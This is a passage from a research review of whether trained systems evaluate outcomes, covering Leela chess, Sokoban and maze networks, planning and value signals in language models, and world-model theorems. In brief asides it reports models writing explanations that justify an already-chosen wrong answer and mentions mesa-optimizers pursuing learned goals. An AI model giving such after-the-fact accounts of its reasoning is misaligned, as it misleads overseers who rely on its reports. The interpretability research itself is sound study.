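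The policy head would fail this test much as an extensively trained rat fails devaluation, but in neither case does failure establish what happens internally. In some tactical positions, Leela's policy network favors a move partly because of the moves that can follow it. That is closer to evaluating outcomes than anything found so far in a robot trained by behavioral cloning. But the network doesn't consistently rank moves by their results. An irrelevant pawn or a general preference for caution can lead it to rank another move above one that forces a win. It still plays strong chess, and most of the evaluation behind that strength took place in the searches it learned from.

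## Puzzle and maze networks trained by reward

The chess networks learned from examples that a search program had scored or chosen. Networks that learn by trial and error get only rewards, so any planning or evaluation inside them must have developed during training. Researchers have examined two of these networks in unusual detail, one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and one that looks for cheese in a maze.

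### A push that cannot be undone

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, usually four of each on an 8 × 8 playing area. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner can't be moved again.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built levels around a less obvious mistake. In these levels, the only entrance to a corridor is a target with a box beside it, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target immediately earns a reward of 1, but the box then blocks the corridor, so the player can't reach the far box or earn the 10 for finishing the level.

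Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban without giving it a planner or a model of the game. The network has three layers, each with a memory made of many grids, or channels, that match the board square by square. It runs through the layers three times before each move and carries the memory over to the next move. It solved 99% of new levels of the kind it had trained on, while a design with built-in forward simulation solved 84%.

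When the researchers held the player still for up to ten steps at the start, the networks solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not arranged like the board, did not improve. The extra time evidently lets the network compute something useful, but the experiment doesn't show what. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a network of this design gives itself extra time by pacing in circles at the start of a level. They could also predict its actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal activity.

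### Reading and rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and used probes to read its memory. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the player's steps. Both did far better than probes that received only the board. The predictions for all squares together form a plan, with lines of arrows connecting boxes to targets.

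The plan develops over several passes through the network. Some lines grow forward from boxes and others backward from targets until they meet, which resembles bidirectional search.

To test whether the plan controls behavior, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route. They added the internal pattern for "never steps here" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The network then took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% with random patterns. In similar levels with a short and a long route for a box, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% with random patterns.

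The corridor levels show how a late result can affect an early step. With a corridor of length 2, the network solved at least half the levels without extra time. To do the same, it needed two steps of waiting for length 10 and three for length 14. During the wait, the plan grew backward from the far box until it reached the entrance, where it required the player to step onto the target. The network then switched to pushing the near box out of the way. Adding the pattern for that step by hand had a similar effect to waiting. So the network can avoid the push that blocks the corridor because it conflicts with a later step, without estimating how much reward it would lose.

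Bush and colleagues argue that the network also evaluates its plans. In their examples, it first assigns two boxes to the same target, then finds another target for one of them. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new one. But when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched in only three of the five examples they show. An agent that compared routes by length should have switched every time. The examples are too few to give a rate, but they suggest the network is more reliable at checking whether a route works than at checking whether a better one exists.

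### How a path grows and disappears

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the connections that build these plans. In the network studied, 59 of the 96 channels store paths. For example, high activation at one square of a "box right" channel means the network will push a box right from that square. Some channels hold the next ten or so moves and others hold later ones, so a plan can have two boxes cross the same square at different times. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%.

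Short pieces of path first appear next to boxes and targets. The network's connections then copy the activation one square at a time, straight ahead or, more weakly, around a corner. These connections encode where a push will move a box, so they are part of a world model, although nobody trained the network to predict anything about the board.

Walls produce negative activation, which spreads back along any path that runs into them. In one level, a path growing backward from the target came to a junction, continued straight, then turned and hit a wall. The negative activation spread back and weakened that branch, and the other branch took over and reached the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it.

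Two paths may also lead from the same box in different directions. The channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the path with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Removing the inhibiting connections between two directions left both paths active.

These channels can be used to control behavior more precisely than the earlier probes, which Taufeeque and colleagues criticize for also picking up activity that merely correlates with the plan. Editing the channels for the player's own movement changed the player's next action as intended in 53% of trials, compared with 21% for edits based on a probe.

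### Whether the strongest path is the most valuable

Taufeeque and colleagues compare a path's activation to an action value. Targets add positive activation and walls add negative activation. Both spread along the path, and the network chooses the direction with the stronger activation. Q-learning likewise passed a box's reward back to the first step at the fork.

The activation doesn't track reward. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1 in training, so a longer path should have a lower value. The researchers tested this on a level where a box could reach its target by a path of 7 squares or one of 13. They wrote both paths into the network's memory, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although its step penalties would total at least 0.6 more. The activation along the longer path was stronger on arrival because the last part of that path was straight.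 When the longer path had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

The network tends to choose short paths because they are usually completed first, and a completed path suppresses the alternatives. Fixed biases, such as stronger self-reinforcement for "down" than for "right", break ties.

Activation fades along very long paths, as a discounted value would, but this looks more like a weak signal than a lower value assigned to long routes. The fading happens on boards larger than those used in training, where it disrupts the plan. The network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, and making the relevant connections 1.2 times as strong let it solve them up to 25 × 25.

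The activation works as a value in one limited respect. It ranks directions that lead to a target above directions that lead to a wall, and this ranking affects what the network does. This barely meets the definition of outcome evaluation used here. When several routes succeed, speed of completion and built-in biases determine which one the network takes.

The network would also fail a devaluation test, because its input is a picture of the board and contains no information about rewards. If pushing boxes onto targets became worthless, the network would keep doing it. Training has fixed what counts as good for the network, much as natural selection has for *E. coli*.

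Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that mesa-optimizers exist. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for trained systems that pursue goals through their own internal reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues have strong evidence for internal planning, but their evidence for a learned value function, the other part of their case, is weaker because the supposed values do not depend on the length of the plan.

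### A critic that the player never consults

The Sokoban network explicitly estimates future reward. Its final layers output both a score for each action (the policy) and this estimate (the critic). During training, Guez and colleagues used a policy-gradient update that subtracts the critic's estimate from the return.

After training, the network that Bush and colleagues studied always takes the action with the highest policy score, so the critic has no further role. Four channels, one for each direction, carry the next move from the plan to the policy output without passing through the critic. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the move in 99.7% of trials by editing these channels.

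Training a critic can still influence the policy indirectly, because the two outputs share most of the network and changes that improve the critic's predictions also alter the information the policy receives. But the influence is probably mainly in the other direction, with the critic depending on the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the critic estimates reward by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the critic's estimate depends on path length even though the choice between paths does not, and a player that used this estimate might have rejected the 13-square path. Leela's value head could similarly correct mistakes that its policy head made.

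### A maze network that heads for the corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network to reach a piece of cheese, which earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) then studied how the network behaved when the cheese was elsewhere.

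The network reached the cheese in 71% of 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separate at some point. In many of the others, it passed the turn to the cheese and went toward the corner. Three distances predicted with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The most informative was the distance between the cheese and the corner; without it, accuracy fell to 76%.

The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. Their results would fit a network that compares and ranks two attractions of varying strength. They would also fit one that follows a rule such as "go up and right unless cheese is close", which involves no ranking.

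About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels respond to the position of the cheese. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in one of these 11 channels, to a high value often made the network go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The channels therefore represent the network's target.

These edits gave only partial control. In 13 × 13 mazes, the network's average probability of taking each correct step toward the chosen square was 0.65 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all 11. At 0.65 a step, it would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. The network was hardest to steer to squares far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese's location.

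The channels also carry more than the cheese's position. When the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move still changed in 11%, which should hardly ever happen if the channels encoded only the cheese's position.

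Another experiment bears on whether the network represents how good the cheese is. The researchers recorded the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference usually made the network behave as if the cheese were not there. Adding it a second time did not make the network more likely to go for the cheese. If the pattern measured the cheese's attraction, adding it should have had that effect, unless the attraction was already at its maximum. The pattern is better explained as a record that cheese is present at a certain place. So the maze network represents a target, but these experiments don't establish that it evaluates outcomes.

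### Whether reward tends to produce evaluation

The tasks may explain some of the difference. These mazes have no loops, and a wrong turn only wastes time, so even the wall-follower would find the cheese. In Sokoban, a wrong push can make the level unsolvable, and the network has to handle levels it has never seen. Such conditions plausibly favor planning and some way of rejecting bad plans. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task, because only the Sokoban network has a memory, and researchers looked for plans in that network and for a target in the maze network.

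The result is fairly robust within Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and the connections that extend them in four more networks trained from random starting points, and inhibition between directions in most of them. In their main network, the inhibition appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in one-layer and nine-layer versions, and preliminary evidence of them in a network with no memory. They also have early results from a simplified *Pac-Man*.

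But all of these networks play on small grids, and nearly all keep their internal activity in the layout of the board. This layout makes it easy to extend a path by copying activation to the next square. Sokoban also suits bidirectional search unusually well, because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how even the best-studied network switches between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes its plan.

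The Sokoban network is a counterexample to the claim that evaluation arises only when engineers build it in or supply examples from an evaluator. But two small networks can't show how often reward training produces evaluation. A more direct test would train the same network on a version of Sokoban where the player can also pull boxes, which makes mistakes reversible. If the network still learned to extend paths but no longer learned to prune them, that would suggest that the danger of irreversible mistakes, and not distant reward alone, had led to evaluation.

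## Language models working on long tasks

A language model used as an agent can spend hours on a task and write down its reasoning along the way, whereas the Sokoban network works from a picture of a small board. The language model only predicts the next token, a word or part of one. A surrounding program runs the model repeatedly, carries out any commands it writes, such as running a file, and adds the results to the text the model reads.

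As of December 2026, language model agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most experiments on what happens inside language models use smaller, open ones, whose internal activity any researcher can examine.

A language-model agent could evaluate outcomes while computing a single token, in which case the evaluation could be detected only by examining the model's internal activity. It could also compare options in the text it writes before acting, or use a tool that measures how good a result is, such as a set of tests for a program.

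### Whether shallow circuits are enough

According to an argument from March 2026, language models can be capable without evaluating outcomes because each is a huge collection of shallow circuits. The computation for one token passes through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, which leaves no room for a long search. Training has instead stored a vast number of shallow circuits, and the model quickly finds and combines the ones that fit the situation. The model would then resemble a lookup table of circuits, and most of the evaluation would have happened in training. Another part of the argument is that agents that get stuck often try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to work out a new one.

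A language model carries information from one step to the next through its internal activity as well as through the tokens it chooses. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits. The internal activity that later steps can read amounts, in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, to 2,880 numbers per layer for each token. A model can therefore compute something in an early layer at one token and use it in later layers at every token that follows. Treating the token as a bottleneck between steps, as the argument does, leaves out this second route.

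This route is limited because each layer can use only what lower layers have computed. In a model with 100 layers, any chain of more than 100 dependent steps must pass through the written tokens at some point. But a model can write thousands of tokens, so it can carry out thousands of steps in sequence. The Sokoban network similarly built its plans by running three layers many times. So the shallow-circuits argument is plausible for a single token but much weaker for an agent that writes at length.

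*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a draft essay, claims that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. The essay allows that a model can also succeed at a rare task that breaks down into common ones. It does not explain how the model finds a breakdown that works, and finding one may involve evaluation.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Researchers have looked for planning inside language models by studying how they write rhymes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features representing "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model ended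 the line with "habit" much more often and wrote different words before it. When they added a feature for "green", the line could end in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

These features are a target representation, since changing them redirects what the model writes. They do not rank anything.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence came from a few examples in one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. To switch a model from one rhyme to another, they took the average difference in its activity between first lines with the two rhymes and added that difference to its activity at the end of the first line. This worked in every family of models, though less well in the few that already rhymed poorly. It also affected the words before the rhyme, as when one model replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed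 in a golden light".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires the planned word to cause the model to write a context that leads up to it. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 met this standard in simple sentences. When the model was asked to name someone who handles financial records, its features for "accountant" were active and caused it to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, changing the rhyme features changed the last word, but the altered line did not lead to the new rhyme any better than the original line did.

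In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that information about the coming rhyme could be read from activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in up to 63% of completions. The other models, including one with 70 billion weights, referred back to the rhyming word when producing the rhyme. So language models can plan internally, but in these experiments the planning covered about eight tokens, and much good rhyming doesn't depend on it.

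### Walking to a goal on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on a longer task, in which it moved through square grids toward a goal one step at a time. The model received the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before it moved. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes without loops.

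The agent's share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent passes the test of moving the target.

One variation resembles a devaluation test. The agent fetched the key in every run when a locked door blocked its way, but in only 17% of runs when there was no door and the key was useless. An agent with a fixed attraction to keys would have kept collecting it. But some attraction remained. When a grid had two equally short routes and one passed a useless key, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time.

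The researchers also trained probes on the model's internal activity. One probe identified what was on each square with about 75% accuracy before the model reasoned and about 60% afterward. Another predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time before reasoning and 66% afterward. But the next five moves together were easier to predict from activity before the reasoning, where a probe got all five right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's internal activity from representing the layout of the grid toward representing its immediate choice.

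They also compared the agent's mistakes with the map the probe recovered. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map, which suggests the agent was pursuing the goal with an imprecise idea of where things were. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because on an open floor two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal.

Interventions gave weaker results. The researchers replaced the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. This affected the model's moves only when they did it in all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the move. Changing a single layer from which they had decoded the map had no effect. They also probed mainly for a map, a target and a plan, none of which measures how good an outcome is.

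### Values that a model contains but does not use

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for such a measure. They tested three models on a 5 × 5 grid, where the agent sees only the four neighboring squares, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches a request. The agents often repeated actions in loops. The smallest model reached the goal on 13% of grids, and in 81% of its runs it alternated at least once between the same two actions.

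The researchers valued a move by the distance that would remain to the goal on the map known so far, and a click on a product by the average reward over 40 continuations of the task. They trained probes to rank the available actions from the model's internal activity. The table shows how often the model chose a worse action even though the probe had identified the better one, and what happened when the researchers later altered the activity to favor the probe's choice.

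| Model | Task | Model wrong, probe right | Result before and after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grid | 58% | 14% to 30% success |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Grid | 38% | 58% to 64% success |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Grid | 34% | 59% to 68% success |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 44% | 0.47 to 0.50 reward |
| GPT-OSS-20B | WebShop | 40% | 0.42 to 0.46 reward |
| Qwen2.5-32B | WebShop | 40% | 0.36 to 0.45 reward |

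The opposite case, a correct choice with an incorrect reading, made up less than 2% of decisions on the grid. The values resemble the Sokoban network's critic, which estimates future reward without influencing the next move.

Pushing the activity in the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect on the models' choices. The improvements in the table came from pushing it in a different direction. Luo and colleagues found this direction by recording how the activity changed when values differed for an ordinary reason, such as a square being blocked in one version of the grid and free in another. They then added that change to the activity.

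However, this alteration may not act on values. A change learned from blocked and free squares could simply correct the model's map by marking a square as blocked, without affecting how the model chooses. The probe might also be computing values from map information, although it still ranked moves correctly when a detour made straight-line distance misleading. The experiment is good evidence that a model can contain the information needed to rank its options without acting on it, but it doesn't establish that a ranking inside the model controls its choices.

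### A signal for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a signal in Qwen3-8B that does affect behavior. They used conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 each time. Once the player has discovered the rule, success is assured from the moment the dash appears in a new paragraph. To find the signal, the researchers subtracted the model's average activity before that moment from its average activity after it.

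Activity along the resulting direction also tracked success in unrelated tasks. In competition mathematics, it fell sharply just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Raising the activity made the model backtrack less and rate its answers as correct more often, while lowering it had the opposite effects. A similar test would show whether the failure signal in robots trained by behavior cloning affects their behavior.

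The signal fits the definition of a cached value. But like the memory of *E. coli*, it seems to affect only whether the current course continues. When Jiang and colleagues raised the signal on one of several options in a user's message, the model did not pick that option more often. They studied mainly one small model and acknowledge that the signal may partly reflect the guessing game they used to find it.

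*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of steering a model with directions related to correct answers. In small tests, none consistently raised success on new questions. This seems to be only weak evidence against such signals, because raising a model's estimate of success shouldn't be expected to improve its answer. A model whose estimate is wrongly high will continue with its mistake.

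*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) identified a small set of internal numbers from which a probe could predict whether the model would solve a problem. When 1% of the numbers in a single layer, chosen from this set, were set to zero, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75% to 20% on average across the four layers, while zeroing random numbers had almost no effect. Recall of facts hardly changed. The drop in accuracy would also occur if long reasoning required these numbers for something other than evaluating outcomes. A standard method of finding important numbers, which makes no reference to reward, also found some whose removal reduced accuracy by 27 points in one layer. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary.

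### Before and after reinforcement learning

Models trained only to predict text may already have these signals. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* tested this by training several models in a maze with no emotional associations and comparing their activity on rewarded and punished paths. Adding the activity pattern associated with punishment made the models backtrack excessively, refuse requests and express uncertainty, even on tasks unrelated to the maze. The pattern had the same effects on the models before any maze training, so reward had apparently connected the maze to an existing sense of how well things are going.

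Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, which compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to reason at length. A direction in the original model's activity made the reasoning model backtrack but did not have that effect in the original, so training had given a new use to information the original model already contained.

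These results bear on whether a model that imitates people can inherit their evaluation of outcomes. People write differently when a plan is working than when it is failing, so training a model to predict their text favors tracking which is happening. This training puts less pressure on the model to act on that information, because the correct next word always follows, whatever the model predicted, and failing to prepare for later words does little harm. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained on the results of their own writing face more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found more planning in models trained to follow instructions than in the versions trained only on text, although that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

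Training can also attach the signal to things unrelated to success. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 models to prefer a particular word to several others. The preferred word then had the highest value in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When asked to use that word in variable names, the models explained their code less, as they had when the researchers raised the signal directly.

A higher success rate after reinforcement learning would not show that an agent had started to evaluate outcomes. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) points out that success rates don't show whether an agent uses the current state beyond what a fixed routine needs. It compares trained agents with scripted routines, then separately changes what an agent observes and its list of permitted actions to see which the agent responds to.

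### When the evaluation is in the text

Suppose a language model at the fork writes that the best box on the left holds 10, the best on the right holds 7, and 10 is more than 7. It then writes "left". The computation that produces "left" can be very simple because the comparison is already in the text, but the agent as a whole has still carried out decision-time evaluation. If someone tells it that box 2 now holds only 2, it can write out a new comparison and go right.

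The searcher at the fork also consists of steps that do not individually evaluate outcomes, such as reading a number from memory. So even if the shallow-circuits argument is right about every token, the agent could still evaluate outcomes.

This conclusion depends on the text influencing the action. Models sometimes justify a decision they have already made. Maar and colleagues cite research in which models nudged toward a wrong answer often wrote explanations supporting it. Such an explanation isn't an evaluation, even if it looks like one. An experimenter can test whether the text matters by changing the 10 to a 2 in the model's reasoning and letting it continue. If the model still goes left, the comparison didn't affect its choice.

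The grid experiments provide some evidence that the written reasoning affects the model's moves. GPT-OSS-20B made different moves in different runs on the same grid, even though it gave its chosen move a probability close to 1 once it had written its reasoning. Its internal computation is the same whenever the text is the same, and chance enters only when the program picks each token, so the differences between runs must have come from the written tokens. But a stray early word could have committed the model to a direction without any comparison of routes.

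Some of what shapes a model's decisions does not appear in the text it writes. According to *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), a simple probe can estimate from partly finished reasoning how likely a model is to show a given behavior later. Some models do all their reasoning in internal states. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that one such model switched answers after settling on one in 32% of multiple-choice questions. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. The model seems to reject answers that are only superficially attractive, but it might just take longer to find the connection that leads to a better one.

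### Tests and other tools

A programming agent can use a test suite for much of its evaluation. It changes the code, runs the tests, sees which ones fail and tries again. If it only keeps editing until every test passes, it uses the tests as a set point. If it compares two versions by the number of tests they pass and keeps the better one, it ranks outcomes. This ranking happens while the agent works, unlike the selection that can produce a perfect table for the fork.

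Whether the tests belong to the agent depends partly on where one draws the boundary. A hidden test that grades the program after the agent has finished is outside evaluation. A test that the agent runs, and whose result affects its next step, is part of the system that does the task, even if a person wrote it. Without the tests, the model might have no reliable way to tell its better attempts from its worse ones, so one shouldn't credit the model alone with the evaluation.

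Corrupting a tool's output applies the method of altering an internal variable to the whole agent. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted the output of a tool that runs code. Agents built on three different models accepted false results, even though probes of the models' internal activity could distinguish false results from correct ones almost perfectly. As in the shopping and grid tasks, the models contained useful information that did not determine what they did. Altering their internal activity generally made them accept fewer false results but improved accuracy only a little. The strongest alteration made all three models less accurate even when the tool was right.

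## What theorems say an agent with many goals must contain

While experiments can show what a particular chess network or language model contains, some researchers have tried to prove what every sufficiently capable agent must contain. Their theorems are mainly about world models, and a further argument is needed to show that an agent with a world model also evaluates outcomes.

### The good regulator theorem

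In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything, such as a thermostat, that keeps some quantity steady. Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the result, which is zero if the result is always the same and rises as the result becomes less predictable.

Suppose a greenhouse regulator can detect whether the day is sunny or cloudy. If it opens the blinds, the greenhouse reaches 25° on sunny days and 15° on cloudy ones. If it closes the blinds and turns on the lamps, the temperature is 20° in any weather. A regulator that always does the second keeps the entropy of the temperature at zero, the best possible score, yet its behavior doesn't depend on the weather.

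*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a regulator fits the theorem. Under several strong assumptions, the proof shows that a regulator with minimal entropy has a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this assignment of actions to states as a model, so a policy that takes the same action in every state also counts as one. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof leaves out good regulators that Conant and Ashby considered "unnecessarily complex", such as one that picks at random between two equally good actions.

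Entropy doesn't measure how good results are, either. A regulator that heated the greenhouse to 60° every day and killed the plants would score as well as one that kept it at 20°.

Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), a controller of a linear system can reliably cancel a whole class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. For example, it needs a 50-hertz oscillator to cancel a steady 50-hertz hum. Ruffini's own theorem covers a wider range of systems but uses a looser definition, in which a regulator has a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program would shorten a description of the world's program. Neither kind of model has to include a ranking of outcomes.

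Virgo and colleagues prove a version that holds for every good regulator, but they change what "having a model" means. An observer chooses a set of acceptable conditions, and a regulator is good if, from some starting point, it stays within them forever. Such a regulator has a model in the sense that the observer can always interpret its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently with what it senses.

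Suppose a room warms by 1° a minute with the heater on and cools by 1° a minute with it off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 19° and off at 21°. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19° or 20°, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20° or 21°. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. If the heater is on, the room will be at 20° or 21° a minute later. A reading of 21° rules out 20°, and the thermostat switches to "off".

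The same theorem applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such a model trivial. They also stress that the goals and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the regulator. The observer decides which conditions are acceptable, so the theorem can't show that a regulator evaluates outcomes.

### Choices that reveal a probability

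Richens and colleagues start from a more demanding kind of competence. Their agent has a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a description of the goal as part of its input. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

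The agent doesn't have to be optimal. It has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must achieve a goal at least 72% of the time if an optimal agent would achieve it 80% of the time.

The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent must be able to observe the state fully and get from any state to any other. This last condition excludes Sokoban, whose irreversible mistakes seem to favor planning.

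The proof extracts the probabilities by having the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7, and the door then closes by itself. The robot can either take action A and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or take action B and then open it more than k times. Actions A and B only show which goal the robot is pursuing.

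When k is 6, the robot has a 65% chance of opening the door more than six times, so a perfect robot starts with B. When k is 7, it has a 62% chance of opening the door at most seven times, so it starts with A. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability of opening the door on each try. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

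The general result is that the agent's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If the probability P is 0.5 and the agent's failure rate δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.075 for goals of depth 101. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent meets that standard for goals of depth 901. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about how likely the event is.

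Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a model of this kind. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action, its choices place no limits on how likely any given action is to succeed. If such an agent always pushes when told to open a door immediately, we can infer only that pushing works at least as often as pulling. Both might work 90% of the time, or both might work 1% of the time.

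### Recovering the model in practice

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

| Greatest depth of the goals used | Average error, 500 steps of experience | Average error, 10,000 steps of experience |
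|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

At every level of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's premise. The procedure still worked, because they did well on average.

But each agent in this experiment had an explicit world model and chose between the alternatives by comparing their probabilities under that model. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from the choices of an agent that already has one and evaluates outcomes. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a world model would acquire one.

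The premise is also hard to satisfy for very long goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an imperfect agent always acts the same way for a given state and goal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds at every goal depth. Small shortfalls can multiply, so an agent with 99% of the best achievable chance of success on one task has only about 37% of the best achievable chance of succeeding 100 times in a row.

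Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. An agent that succeeds at goals that depend on a particular transition must have an accurate estimate of that transition, even if it is wrong about the rest of the world. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can verify what an agent knows only when that probability is already known. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) likewise prove that agents that can carry out language instructions must have predictive models of part of the world.

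### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. An agent that always tossed a coin to choose between the two alternatives would have at least half the best achievable chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing.

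Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The agent can choose between opening the door r times in a row and failing to open it s times in a row. If each push opens the door with probability 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures to one success, because 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, which is more than 0.3. It prefers one success to four failures, because 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, which is less. From these two choices, an outsider can infer that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32.

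The theorem still holds when the agent can't fully observe the state of the world, even if everything looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that after its first action, the agent can move at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually reach the door and push it the required number of times. Only the initial choice between A and B requires knowledge. The agent may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

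So these goals involve many steps but test very little long-horizon skill. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals concern only its own observations does not need to know the underlying world.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) handles hidden states by using bets about future observations, and requires the agent to do well only on average. Suppose a fixed series of actions has an 80% chance of producing a particular observation. An agent that bets on the observation 90% of the time and against it 10% of the time wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of its bets. Always betting on it would win 80%, so the agent's regret, measured as a share of the best possible result, is (80 − 74) / 80 = 7.5%. A low average regret therefore means the agent seldom makes the worse bet when the odds are clearly uneven.

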